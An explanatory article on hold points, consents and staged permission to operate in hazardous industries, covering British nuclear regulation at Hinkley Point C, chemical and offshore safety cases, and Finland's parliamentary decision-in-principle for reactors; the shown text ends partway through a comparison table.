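# Hold points, consents and staged permission to operate in hazardous industries

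## What permission gates are and how they came about

A permission gate is a point that an activity may not lawfully or contractually pass until a named body has agreed. Nuclear reactors, large chemical plants and offshore oil and gas platforms each have several. A company may need separate approvals to build, to bring dangerous material on site, to start up and to make a serious change. Specialist safety regulators decide most of these, though ministers, parliaments and local planning authorities decide some.

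Most work does not need permission in advance. A firm can open a joinery workshop in Britain without asking first. The law imposes duties on the firm, and an inspector may visit later and stop the work or prosecute if he finds something dangerous. Under a permissioning regime, the activity is unlawful until somebody permits it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, applies this rule to work involving "significant hazard, risk or public concern", according to its *Permissioning and licensing*. Its examples are widespread harm to health and events that could kill several people at once. The rule covers offshore installations, the larger chemical sites, explosives factories and firms that strip asbestos.

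Those criteria leave much room for interpretation. When HSE published a discussion document on high-hazard regulation in 2000, respondents asked for clearer reasons why some industries face a permissioning regime. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Health and Safety Commission, then HSE's parent body, drafted a policy statement partly to answer them. Countries also differ on whether the same hazard requires permission. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, compared the regimes for an American audience in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012). He pointed out that US chemical plants must carry out a hazard analysis much like the British one, but that no US regulator judges the resulting plan before the plant starts up.

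Some US officials preferred it that way. Hopkins cites James Watson, then head of the US offshore safety regulator, who argued that companies that rely on government audits stop managing their own risks. British inspectors shared the worry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Dick Pape, a deputy chief nuclear inspector, described efforts to stop new licensees from becoming dependent on his inspectorate. Britain responded by keeping the gate but requiring the company to make the case for going ahead.

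### Who holds the permission and what they must show

The company that holds the permission is called the licensee in nuclear law and usually the operator in other industries. That company is responsible for safety, and a regulator's approval does not shift the responsibility, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom’s Tenth National Report* (2026) restates for reactors. A British nuclear site licence names one company and one site, and the company cannot transfer it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator, attaches a standard set of legally binding conditions to the licence, typically 36. Most set a goal and leave the licensee to work out how to meet it, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026).

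These conditions let ONR impose a hold point, a defined stage that the licensee may not pass until ONR releases it. ONR often does so by granting a consent, a formal written permission for one step. Some of ONR's powers to impose and release hold points come from the licence conditions themselves (primary powers) and others from the licensee's own procedures (derived powers). A hold point's release criteria are the evidence and conditions that the parties agree in advance for lifting it.

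The main piece of evidence is the safety case, a documented argument, with supporting analysis, that an activity is safe enough. Chemical sites call it a safety report. The operator identifies what could go wrong, chooses controls and explains its choices, and sets a measurable performance standard for each critical control. The regulator then challenges the argument, without redoing the work, and accepts or rejects it. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) tells inspectors to sample the evidence, looking hardest where the hazard is highest or the control weakest. According to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an Australian offshore safety official, once a regulator accepts a case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the plant in any way the case does not describe.

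Wilkinson thought that most of the benefit came from writing the safety case. One operator, preparing for the British offshore rules, moved its living quarters onto a separate structure linked to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge, a length based on the predicted effects of a pipe failure. Another found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Wilkinson supported safety cases and chose these examples, which don't show how many accidents were avoided. He also conceded that some poorly run installations submitted cases that made them look better than they were. The Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod aircraft missed the hazards that led to a fatal crash in Afghanistan in 2006. The service had approved the document internally, and no outside regulator had read it. Hopkins concluded that an unscrutinised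 safety case may be worthless.

The British standard for how safe an operation must be is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes how courts read the phrase as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second relief system would cost £1 million and prevent harm worth £400,000 over the plant's life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but under ALARP the operator may well have to build it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. No statute sets the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and Hopkins calls the test inherently vague. In practice, courts look to good industry practice. An operator that falls below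 it will struggle to defend itself, though meeting it does not guarantee a successful defence.

### The life of a reactor

Before ONR grants a nuclear site licence, the applicant must show that the location suits the installation and that they will control the land for long enough, which for a power station can mean several hundred years, including decommissioning. The applicant can clear the ground and put up ordinary buildings without a licence.

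For the regulator, construction starts with the first structural concrete for buildings important to nuclear safety. After several years of building, engineers test the plant without fuel. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, they fill the cooling circuits and pressurise them cold, then run the pumps until friction heats the water to operating temperature. These tests can reveal faults in valves, pumps and instruments while the reactor holds nothing radioactive.

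Fuel loading comes next. Fresh uranium fuel gives off little radiation, so a mistake is still fairly easy to reverse. Operators then reduce the neutron-absorbing material in the core until each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. This is first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Power is close to zero at first, and the operators raise it in steps, pausing at each to compare the reactor's behaviour with the predictions.

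Running a reactor at power permanently changes the hazard. Fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat after shutdown, at about 6 or 7 per cent of the previous power in the first moments, and the fuel needs cooling for years. Britain's insurance rules also take account of changes in hazard. A licensee may ask to delay its third-party liability cover until fuel arrives on site, because the chance and scale of harm to outsiders may be negligible before then.

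Commercial operation lasts for decades, with planned outages when crews replace part of the fuel and inspect parts they cannot reach while the reactor is running. In a pressurised water reactor, these outages typically come every 18 to 24 months. Restarting after one may require permission. Renewal comes when the plant nears the end of its first licence term or its expected life. US operating licences expire and the owner must apply to extend them, whereas a British site licence runs indefinitely and the licensee reviews safety periodically. After final shutdown, the licensee removes the fuel and dismantles the plant. In Britain, its responsibility for the site normally ends only when ONR accepts that no danger from radiation remains.

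### The main gates in three industries

The table gives the principal gates in Great Britain.

| Installation | Gate | Who decides | Is a yes legally required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Generic assessment of the design | ONR and the environmental regulators | No, the process is optional |
| Reactor | Justification: benefits of the practice outweigh harm to health | Environment ministry | Yes, before operation |
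| Reactor | Planning permission or development consent | Planning authority, or a minister for major projects | Yes, where planning law applies |
| Reactor | Nuclear site licence | ONR, after consulting the environmental regulator | Yes, before safety-related construction |
| Reactor | Funded plan for decommissioning | Energy minister | Yes for power stations, before licensable use of the site |
| Reactor | First safety-related concrete, arrival of fuel, first criticality | ONR | Yes, where ONR sets a hold point |
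| Chemical plant | Hazardous substances consent | Usually the local planning authority, on HSE's advice | Yes, at or above set quantities |
| Chemical plant (larger sites) | Safety report | HSE with the environmental regulator | Yes, the operator must have the regulators' conclusions before starting |
| Offshore platform | Notification of the design | HSE with the offshore environmental regulator | No, the regulators comment |
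| Offshore platform | Safety case for operation | The same regulators | Yes, operating without acceptance is an offence |
| Offshore platform | Material change to the accepted case | The same regulators | Yes |

Hazardous substances consent is about whether a dangerous quantity of a substance should be in a particular place. HSE's *Hazardous substance consent* estimates that getting it takes between 6 and 12 months. HSE only advises, and the local authority decides.

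### Why the gates come early

The simplest reason for requiring permission in advance is that some harm cannot be undone. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can order a guard, and a trade can learn from accidents that mostly injure one person at a time. With a reactor or a large store of flammable gas, the first serious failure may be a catastrophe. Fines and compensation cannot bring back the dead or quickly clean the land.

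Early choices also close off safer designs. In the late 1940s Britain was building two air-cooled reactors, the Windscale piles, to make plutonium for weapons. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed the atomic research centre at Harwell, returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the cooling air needed filtering. The builders put massive filters, which colleagues called Cockcroft's follies, at the top of the two chimneys instead of the base because the chimneys were already well advanced, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts in an article on the later fire.

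A retrofit was possible at Windscale, but at Hartlepool in the early 1970s it was expensive. The nuclear inspectorate stopped construction there because an inspector was unhappy with the boiler design, and redesign and modification took nearly 18 months. The utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, feared more demands of this kind late in a project, and its concern led to the safety report that a licensee now submits before construction. The early gate therefore partly served the company's interest too. ONR justifies its hold point at first concrete on the ground that bad construction can undermine safety years later, when the reactor is running.

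Permission gates also give the regulator leverage. Before a plant is built, the applicant must persuade the regulator and cannot proceed without its approval. Once the plant is running, the regulator has to find grounds to intervene, and the owner can contest them. Hopkins gives an example from the BP refinery at Texas City, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency proposed $87 million in further fines, partly because existing relief valves fell short of an industry standard. BP accepted the standard for new installations but not for existing ones, arguing that it was only a recommended practice. As Hopkins says, a duty like ALARP would have weakened that defence, so the lack of a gate is only part of the explanation.

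A regulator's leverage also depends on the operator wanting to take the next step. Jim Furness, a British nuclear inspector, noted that withholding consent to start up has little effect on a licensee that has permanently shut down its reactor. As spending on a project grows, so does the pressure on everyone, including the regulator, to approve the next step.

### The laws and the accidents behind them

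The United States introduced reactor licensing when it opened the industry to private companies, not in response to a disaster. An Act of 1946 had reserved ownership of reactors and their fuel to the federal government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. A company first needed a construction permit, then an operating licence once the commission found that the finished plant matched its application. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

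Britain had reactors before it had a licensing law. Calder Hall joined the national grid in 1956, according to the NDA Archives timeline, and in October 1957 one of the Windscale piles caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Parliament responded with the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's forerunner. The Act dealt with liability as well as safety, and *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) treats the fire as a turning point in liability law. The new regime did not cover Windscale, because the Atomic Energy Authority's sites were exempt. Fuel processing came under the law around 1970, but the authority itself kept its exemption until the 1990s.

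The chemical industry's rules grew out of two accidents in the 1970s. At Flixborough in Lincolnshire, in 1974, tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped after a badly executed modification and exploded. Wilkinson reports 28 people killed and 36 injured on the site, and 53 more casualties outside it. In 1976 an expert committee proposed that operators should identify major hazards, control them and limit the consequences, partly by keeping homes and dangerous plants apart. That same year a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud containing dioxin over nearby towns. The European directive named after Seveso drew heavily on the British ideas, and Britain applied it in 1984 by requiring operators to produce a written safety report. The second Seveso directive, of 1996, added a duty to wait for the authorities' conclusions.

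Offshore oil and gas adopted permission gates late. On 6 July 1988 gas condensate leaked and ignited on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990, and its central recommendation was that every operator should submit a safety case to the regulator and have it accepted. Until then the Department of Energy had overseen both offshore safety and production. The Offshore Safety Act 1992 completed the transfer of responsibility for safety to HSE and gave it a legal basis for replacing the old rules with goal-setting ones (Barrell, 1992). The first offshore safety case regulations followed later that year and applied to existing platforms as well as new ones.

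## Choosing, setting and releasing a hold point

British nuclear regulation shows most fully how a regulator runs hold points, because ONR publishes its instructions to inspectors and the reports behind its larger decisions. The system starts from the site licence, in which condition 19 covers the construction and installation of new plant, condition 20 design changes during construction, and condition 22 experiments on existing plant and changes to it.

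The three conditions, set out in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), share a structure. The licensee must write its own arrangements for controlling the work, divide the work into stages where appropriate, and produce documents that justify the work's safety. ONR may then specify that the licensee needs ONR's consent to begin, or to go from one stage to the next. Under conditions 19 and 22, ONR can also order the work to stop, and it may not resume without ONR's consent. Condition 21 covers commissioning, the testing and first operation of a new plant. Unless ONR specifies a stage, or the licensee's own arrangements give ONR a role in the decision, the licensee decides for itself when to move to the next stage.

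### Six powers in the licence

ONR counts six primary powers in the standard conditions.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names a stage, document or arrangement that then carries an extra duty | Makes one construction stage subject to consent (condition 19) |
| Consent | Permits a particular step | Lets the licensee begin that stage (condition 19) |
| Approval | Fixes an arrangement, so that the licensee cannot alter it without asking again | Approves emergency arrangements (condition 11) |
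| Direction | Orders the licensee to act or stop | Shuts down a plant (condition 31) |
| Agreement | Relaxes a requirement | Allows a longer gap between maintenance checks (condition 28) |
| Notification | Gives notice that triggers a duty | Rejects a member of the licensee's safety committee (condition 13) |

ONR must exercise all of these in writing. It sets a hold point by specification, notification or direction, and lifts it only by granting consent in a licence instrument, the formal document it uses to exercise a power. A licensee that fails to comply with a primary power commits an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, according to ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023).

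In the same guidance, ONR calls primary powers inflexible and often unnecessary. Inspectors seldom use them for construction. ONR's *LC19*, a guide to inspecting against condition 19, says that formal specifications and approvals are rare and that most permissions rest on derived powers.

### Powers the licensee gives ONR

The licensee's procedures that give ONR derived powers might, for example, bar a certain class of work until ONR has agreed to it. ONR often replies with a licence instrument here too, usually an agreement. It can also acknowledge a proposal, which lets the licensee go ahead, or notify the licensee that it intends to assess the proposal first, in which case the work must wait. A derived power of specification lets ONR single out a proposal that the licensee's own rules would have allowed to proceed. The licensee's procedures cannot give ONR powers of approval, consent or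 direction.

ONR's *LC20* (2021), a guide to condition 20, accepts that derived powers have no formal legal basis and that a licensee that ignores one does not automatically commit an offence. ONR would consider enforcement in proportion to the safety significance, and could fall back on its primary powers. A licensee that breaks its own hold point procedure may also breach its licence, because condition 19 obliges it to implement its arrangements as well as write them.

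A licensee does not have to offer derived powers, but doing so makes ONR less likely to require formal consents. The licensee can also revise derived powers as the project changes, after consulting ONR.

ONR has an even lighter form of control, called "enhanced implementation management and control". The parties set and release these hold points by email, by ordinary letter or in the minutes of a meeting with a quorum and terms of reference. The inspector justifies the decision in a decision record, without the full assessment report that a licence instrument needs. ONR uses this route for less significant work, or to monitor work that a licence instrument has already allowed. These hold points also get their force from the licensee's arrangements, so a breach leads to the same choice of responses. For some proposals, ONR only receives the documents for information, and the licensee proceeds.

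### Choosing the level of control

The lead inspector chooses among these routes by considering the hazard and risk, the complexity and novelty of the work, and the margins of safety. The inspector also considers the capability of the equipment, the effect on important systems, how much safety depends on people acting correctly, and the licensee's regulatory history. ONR does not score or weight these factors, so two inspectors could reasonably disagree about a borderline case.

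The licensee first classifies each of its own proposals. ONR's *LC22*, the guide to condition 22, puts in the top category any change that could substantially increase radiological risk if it were badly designed or carried out. One marker is a possible off-site dose above 5 millisieverts, a little less than the average person in Britain receives in two years. ONR wants licensees to classify proposals by their worst outcome, however unlikely. It warns that classifying by risk often produces lower categories, and that the assumptions behind the risk estimate may be wrong.

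ONR generally concentrates on the top category. An inspection may be enough for a decision, without a separate specialist assessment, when the work follows existing arrangements, contains nothing new or complex, or belongs to a series that ONR has already permitted.

### Gating work that involves no radiation

A reactor building contains nothing radioactive for most of its construction, but some of the work still needs ONR's permission before it can proceed. The licensee must have reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable by the time the hazard appears, and ONR wants to judge, while changes are still cheap, whether the licensee will do so.

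The guidance refers to preventing "negative" or "reverse" risk arguments. ONR does not spell these out, but their logic follows from the ALARP test. The £1 million relief system in the earlier example would prevent harm worth £400,000, and the licensee may well have to include it while the plant exists only on drawings. If the licensee builds the plant without the system, and fitting one then means cutting through finished concrete at a cost of £20 million, the cost is fifty times the benefit. The licensee can then argue that the law no longer requires the system. It may add that the retrofit would endanger workers more than the missing system endangers anyone. Either argument could be correct by then, so the licensee would have lowered the standard it has to meet by building first.

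Even without hold points, ONR has some protection against this. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, inspectors disregard whether a company can afford a safety measure and, like the courts, look to current good practice. But the legal test still takes the cost of a measure into account, and that cost rises as construction proceeds.

ONR also allows a licensee to adopt a design change during construction before it has the full justification, because the nuclear risk does not arise until later. The licensee has to list the missing work, track it and finish it before introducing any radiological hazard. A project may therefore pass several hold points with parts of its safety argument incomplete.

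### From first meeting to licence instrument

Long before it asks for a release, the licensee proposes candidate hold points in a schedule, with target dates, and ONR decides which of them to control. Hinkley Point C, a twin-reactor power station under construction in Somerset, had a hold point before the bulk installation of mechanical, electrical and ventilation equipment. ONR allowed that phase to begin in late 2021, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the workforce would rise to 4,000 for it.

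In early meetings, which ONR calls early engagement, the lead inspector finds out what the licensee wants to do, what could go wrong and what evidence it will produce. ONR can say at this stage if the plan departs from good practice or would rule out a safer option. The inspector also decides whether the work needs a regulatory hold point and which specialists should look at it. The licensee is responsible for defining the evidence. Where ONR has specified a hold point under derived powers, the licensee and ONR should agree the release criteria and method. ONR typically advises licensees to plan on three months for the permission.

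The licensee then reviews its own case. Condition 13 requires it to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. The committee only advises, but a licensee that intends to reject the advice must tell ONR and give its reasons. Some licensees also have an internal regulator, a team within the company that checks whether a project is ready to proceed. ONR expects to receive the safety submission only after the last internal committee has cleared it, and asks licensees to submit early enough that the project does not have to wait for ONR.

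After the formal request arrives, specialist inspectors assess a sample of the evidence. The lead inspector may also arrange a readiness inspection to see whether the licensee is putting its arrangements into practice on site. The findings and a recommendation go into a project assessment report. A manager reviews the report, an independent inspector checks details such as legal wording and document references, and an official with delegated authority issues the licence instrument.

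ONR has an enhanced decision-making process for exceptional cases. The decision maker or the division director can invoke it at any time before the manager signs the report. They might do so when a decision would raise risk temporarily to lower it in the long term, when it relies heavily on the "strategic factors" in ONR's enforcement model, or when they expect press coverage or a serious challenge from the licensee.

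The decision maker sends the unsigned report to chosen colleagues, typically another superintending inspector and an independent inspector. They have about five working days to state in writing whether they support the decision. To avoid groupthink, they may not confer or share their answers until everyone has replied. Each of them must support the decision. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, the division director may convene a panel.

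These colleagues normally work for ONR, and they give a view on the decision without repeating the review of the report. The process is therefore better at catching one manager's mistake than one that most of the organisation shares.

### The first reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C

The licensee at Hinkley Point C, NNB GenCo, divided construction and commissioning into stages separated by its own numbered hold points. ONR examined the company's procedure for releasing them before granting the licence in 2012. According to ONR's *LC19 construction or installation*, ONR had only limited evidence of the procedure in use but judged it adequate for licensing.

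Hold point 2.2.11 came before the installation of the unit 1 reactor pressure vessel, the steel container for the reactor core, which is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. The station's safety case relies on unusually demanding requirements for the vessel's materials, manufacture, inspection and analysis. It does not include a plan for surviving the vessel's failure, because nobody can show that the consequences would be tolerable.

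Installing the vessel meant moving it from an on-site store into the reactor building and lowering it on to a support ring. The main dangers were injuries to workers and damage to the vessel or nearby structures. The project inspector wrote in ONR's assessment report for this decision, *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), that ONR would probably not have used a licence instrument for those risks alone.

ONR was mostly concerned about how the manufacturers had made the vessel. It had used the lighter form of control when the vessel left the Framatome factory in France in November 2022, and several questions were still open. Some of the work supporting the claims about the vessel's integrity was unfinished, and the factory had a history of quality shortfalls. Japan Steel Works had irregularities in its records for some nuclear forgings, and ONR needed to know whether these affected the vessel. ONR also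 wanted to explain publicly why it trusted such an important component, and formal consent would produce a published report. In July 2023 it specified that NNB GenCo needed consent before starting installation, which gave the company more than a year's notice.

An NNB GenCo panel had already considered a list of expectations for the release in April 2023, and revised it after advice from the nuclear safety committee. The final list had 26 items, on subjects from lifting equipment to security. The panel reviewed the evidence at two meetings in July and August 2024, and an ONR specialist observed the second. The internal regulator was content with the project's readiness, provided the project completed three further actions. In September the safety committee spent 90 minutes on the hold point, and every member supported lifting it.

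The formal request followed in October 2024. Twelve actions were still open, and NNB GenCo planned to finish them in the four weeks before the move. ONR intended to issue the consent about a week before the move, after hearing the outcome of each action.

ONR's specialists also followed up the questions about manufacture. NNB GenCo had recorded 20 open points after the vessel left the factory, and work was still under way on six of them. The specialists concluded that these six did not affect installation and could stay open until hot functional testing, when engineers run the plant at operating temperature without fuel. ONR's earlier assessment of the reactor design had produced 64 findings for the licensee to close by installation. ONR agreed to later deadlines for 15 of them because the related work would happen after the vessel was in place. The licensee had closed the others.

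The deferrals were reasonable on the evidence ONR had. No fuel would be present, and the remaining work on the open points would mostly confirm earlier findings. But a bad result would be much harder to deal with after installation. NNB GenCo would by then be connecting the rest of the cooling circuit to the vessel, and removing the vessel would cost far more than keeping it in its store. The company could also make a reverse risk argument that it could not have made before.

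In late 2024, ONR granted consent to install the vessel through licence instrument 529. ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* described the installation as the first of its kind in Britain for more than 30 years. The assessment report, which had helped to justify the consent, came out in February 2025, after the vessel was in place.

### The second vessel

In 2026 ONR released the unit 2 vessel for installation under flexible permissioning, its term for the routes that avoid primary powers, after a single readiness inspection. In *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation*, Mahtab Khan, ONR's head of regulation at Hinkley Point C, explained that the unit 1 installation had been complex and the first in decades, and had left ONR confident in the licensee's arrangements. The second vessel was as important to safety as the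 first, but the work was no longer new and the licensee had a record of doing it.

The May 2026 inspection found no shortfalls. The inspector gave advice on four sensitive tasks in the lifting plan, and the company made improvements during the visit. According to ONR's inspection summary, *Hinkley Point C*, the permission did not depend on NNB GenCo finishing its preparations. ONR was confident that the company's own hold point process, which includes the internal regulator, would deal with the remaining preparations. On unit 1, ONR had waited for updates on each open action before issuing its consent.

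ONR reported that the approval took much less time but gave no figure. Its announcement and inspection summary cover the lifting arrangements, the vessel's condition in storage and the readiness of the building. Neither explains how ONR satisfied itself about the vessel's manufacture, the subject that had led it to require formal consent for unit 1.

Under ONR's general policy for repeated designs, an existing plant can serve as the template for the next, generally without reopening settled ALARP arguments, provided that overall nuclear risks are low, timescales are reasonable and the licensee takes account of what it has learned. Khan expects lessons from Hinkley Point C to carry over to Sizewell C, its twin under construction in Suffolk. The policy makes most sense for the lifting plan, which is much the same each time. Each vessel has its own forgings, welds and test records, so a sound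 first vessel is weaker evidence that the second is sound.

### How hold points fail

Each deferred item can look harmless while the total grows. At Hinkley Point C, ONR considered whether each open point affected the installation. It also found a shortfall concerning the combined structural risk to the "safe ends", the pieces welded to the vessel's nozzles so that site welders need not join two different metals. ONR judged this minor and let the installation proceed. At operating plants, ONR tells inspectors to count modifications that are physically complete but not formally closed out. A long list may point to wider problems with training or management.

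A licensee can also avoid needing ONR's permission for a large change by splitting it into several small ones, each in a category that doesn't require permission. This can happen unintentionally, because large projects naturally proceed in stages. ONR expects the licensee to assess related changes together and, where appropriate, to put them in a single proposal categorised by their combined effect. Staged work may need a "master" proposal covering all of it. ONR also advises inspectors to sample low-category work occasionally on large projects, to keep the option of intervening in it, and to look out for preparatory work that carries little risk itself but would prevent a safer design later. These checks depend on an inspector noticing the problem, since the licensee categorises the work first.

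Early meetings can do harm if they turn into reviews of unfinished documents. The licensee may assume that ONR has accepted a draft, and ONR's comments may influence the licensee's internal reviewers. ONR's independence may suffer too. When a programme is short of time, ONR may take a mature draft so that its specialists can start reading, but it should give no formal feedback until the final submission arrives.

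ONR's *Comprehensive changes made to nuclear licensing regime guidance* (2026) announced a new version of its licensing guide, which encourages prospective applicants to contact the regulator at the earliest possible stage. Early contact is compatible with the rule on drafts if the meetings deal with ONR's expectations and leave the company's reviewers to judge the document.

There is less evidence on setting too many gates. ONR warns that placing modifications in too high a category diverts attention from those that really affect nuclear safety. Every licence instrument also needs a report, a management review and an independent check. ONR limits its own workload by choosing among the licensee's hold points and examining only what matters for its decision at each one. At Hinkley Point C it was interested in only some of the 26 expectations for the vessel, but NNB GenCo's panel still had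 to review the evidence for all of them.

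## Parliament, local government and referendums as gates

A nuclear regulator decides whether a reactor is safe enough to build and run, but it has no mandate to decide whether the country needs the electricity or whether the nearest town should have to accept the plant. Several countries put those questions to politicians or voters, usually before the detailed safety review. Finland has the most formal procedure. Under its 1987 nuclear law, nobody can get a licence to build a large reactor until the government has declared the project to be in line with "the overall good of society" and Parliament has let the declaration stand.

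### Finland's decision-in-principle

Finnish law calls this declaration a decision-in-principle. The Nuclear Energy Act (available in English on Finlex, the state's legal database) requires one for any power reactor above 50 megawatts of thermal output and for any waste repository. The company applies to the government with an outline of the plant, its finances, the site, and its plans for fuel and waste. An application may list several possible reactor types and locations, according to *Before construction of nuclear facility*, a guide to the Finnish process.

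The ministry responsible for energy then collects opinions. The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), Finland's nuclear regulator, writes a preliminary safety assessment. The environment ministry, the host municipality's council and the neighbouring councils submit statements. The company publishes a report on the project, and the ministry holds a public meeting in the host municipality.

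The government cannot approve the plant without the host council's support, but neighbouring councils only give opinions. The government must also find that no facts have emerged to suggest that the company could not build the plant safely. This is a much lower standard than a safety case must meet. If the project meets it, the government weighs the benefits and drawbacks, especially for energy supply, the site and its environment, and the arrangements for fuel and waste.

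Only government approvals go to Parliament; refusals do not. MPs may reverse an approval or leave it in force, but they cannot amend it or add conditions. Until they have voted, the company may not take steps so expensive that they could hamper Parliament's and the government's freedom to decide. This rule keeps sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered, out of the political debate.

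The company still needs a construction licence and later an operating licence from the government. STUK must also confirm that the finished plant meets the safety requirements before it starts operating. A decision-in-principle is required for the construction licence but does not entitle the company to one.

### What the deciders had in front of them

In April 2008 the utility Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) applied to build a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto, its site on Finland's west coast. According to the *Government Decision-in-Principle of 6 May 2010* (2010), the plant could be either of two reactor types and produce 1,000 to 1,800 megawatts of electricity. TVO put the cost at €3–4 billion. Every household in Eurajoki, the host municipality, and in neighbouring municipalities received a description of the project, and Eurajoki's council voted in favour that December.

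STUK found nothing to suggest that the designs on TVO's list could not be brought into line with Finnish safety rules, but none met all the rules as offered. Some needed fairly minor changes to their systems and others more extensive structural work. The government approved the project in May 2010, so MPs were voting on a range of possible plants, all of which needed changes before they could be licensed.

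The evidence on need was also uncertain. TVO assumed that electricity demand would grow by 1.2 per cent a year. The government knew that consumption had fallen to about 81 terawatt-hours in 2009 but expected it to rise through the 2010s and 2020s. In 2023 Finland used about 80 terawatt-hours. Parliament could judge such a forecast as well as anyone, but need was supposed to be the part of the decision that didn't depend on engineering.

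### Four votes and one reactor

In February 1993 the government backed a fifth Finnish reactor by 11 votes to 6, according to *Finnish Government reiterates its support for fifth nuclear plant* (1993). Parliament rejected it later that year by 107 votes to 90. *Finnish government approves fifth reactor* (2002), by the anti-nuclear network WISE, credits the rejection partly to a campaign aimed at MPs. TVO applied for a similar plant in November 2000. Ten of the 18 ministers supported it, six opposed it and two abstained, according to Down To Earth's *Row n-gulfs Finland* (2002). Parliament approved the plant in May 2002 by 107 votes to 92, and the environment minister, Satu Hassi, resigned. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland* attributes the reversal to a European political climate that had become much friendlier to nuclear power.

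In 2010 the Finnish government considered three reactor applications. It refused the utility Fortum a third unit at its Loviisa plant, according to The Electricity Forum's *Finland approves two new nuclear plants*. It approved TVO's Olkiluoto 4 and a plant by Fennovoima, a new company, at one of two northern sites. Parliament confirmed both approvals on 1 July, by 120 votes to 72 and 121 to 71, according to the Ministry of Employment and the Economy's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units* (2010). It also backed a larger waste repository by 159 to 35. MPs could not vote for the Loviisa unit because the government had already refused it.

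Only the reactor approved in 2002 exists. Olkiluoto 3 was due to operate in about 2009 and began regular production in April 2023.

Olkiluoto 4 failed because its approval expired in 2015. TVO had five years from Parliament's vote to apply for a construction licence, and in May 2014 it asked for five more, citing the delays to Olkiluoto 3. The cabinet refused by 10 votes to 3. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the ministry's reason was that one company could not keep the approval for an uncertain project any longer because of the effect on competition in the electricity market. Prime Minister Alexander Stubb pointed out that the 2010 decision still stood and that TVO could apply before the deadline, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland* (2014). World Nuclear News' *TVO to miss Olkiluoto 4 licence application deadline* reported TVO's announcement that it would not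 apply.

Fennovoima had won approval for a plant of 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts. It then chose a 1,200-megawatt reactor from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. The approval did not cover this reactor, so Parliament had to vote again, and in 2014 it accepted the change by 115 to 74, according to World Nuclear News' *Parliament approves Fennovoima's amendment*. The company applied for a construction licence in June 2015 and still did not have one nearly seven years later. In May 2022, just over two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it cancelled the contract and withdrew the licence application. World Nuclear News' *Fennovoima cancels Hanhikivi 1 contract with Russia* quotes the company blaming the cancellation on the supplier's delays and inability to deliver.

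### The 2026 reform

On 17 June 2026 the Finnish Parliament gave up its power to overturn these decisions by passing a new Nuclear Energy Act. The vote was 126 to 61, according to the minutes of the sitting, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp* (2026). The bill's planned start date is 1 January 2027.

The Finnish Parliament's *Betänkande EkUB 21/2026 rd* (2026), a report by its economic affairs committee, explains the changes. The government will still make a decision-in-principle, but Parliament will only receive a report of it. Projects of up to 50 megawatts of thermal output will now need a decision too, from the ministry. The decision will no longer include a detailed assessment of the site or the technology. STUK will assess those separately, and a company will be able to reuse an approved design elsewhere. The host council will keep its veto, but will exercise it when the company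 applies for a construction licence.

The committee argues that a developer should not have to pay for site and environmental studies before it knows whether the state wants the plant, and should be free to change the design afterwards. The host council will judge a particular reactor on a particular site, with much better information than Eurajoki had in 2008, but by then the company will have spent more and the government will already have endorsed the project.

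Minja Koskela, a Left Alliance MP, argued in the final debate that Parliament represents the whole of society and that nobody should bypass it when judging society's overall interest (Finnish Parliament, *Punkt i protokollet PR 67/2026 rd*, 2026). Opponents on the committee had proposed a compromise in which Parliament would keep the decision on large reactors and the government would decide on small ones (Finnish Parliament, *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd*, 2026). The 61 votes against the Act are a poor measure of support for either position, because Social Democrats who spoke in the debate liked most of the bill but opposed it over the removal of a ban on nuclear explosives.

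MPs in Estonia, which has no reactors, passed a nuclear law by 63 votes to 10 after adding a requirement that parliament approve any decision to build a plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*.

### Switzerland, Sweden, Britain and Japan

The table sets Finland's 1987 procedure beside those of four other countries.

| Gate | Who can refuse | When it falls | What the deciders have | Can they reopen it? |
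|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: decision-in-principle | Host council, government, Parliament | Before major spending | Outline designs, preliminary safety view | It expires, and a changed project needs a new vote |
| Switzerland: general licence | Government, parliament, and voters if enough ask | Before the construction licence | Site, reactor type and size, regulator's review | The authorities can withdraw it if its conditions no longer hold |
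| Sweden: municipal approval | Host council | Before the government's permit, often after years of site studies | Full application and expert opinions | Not once the government has given its permit |
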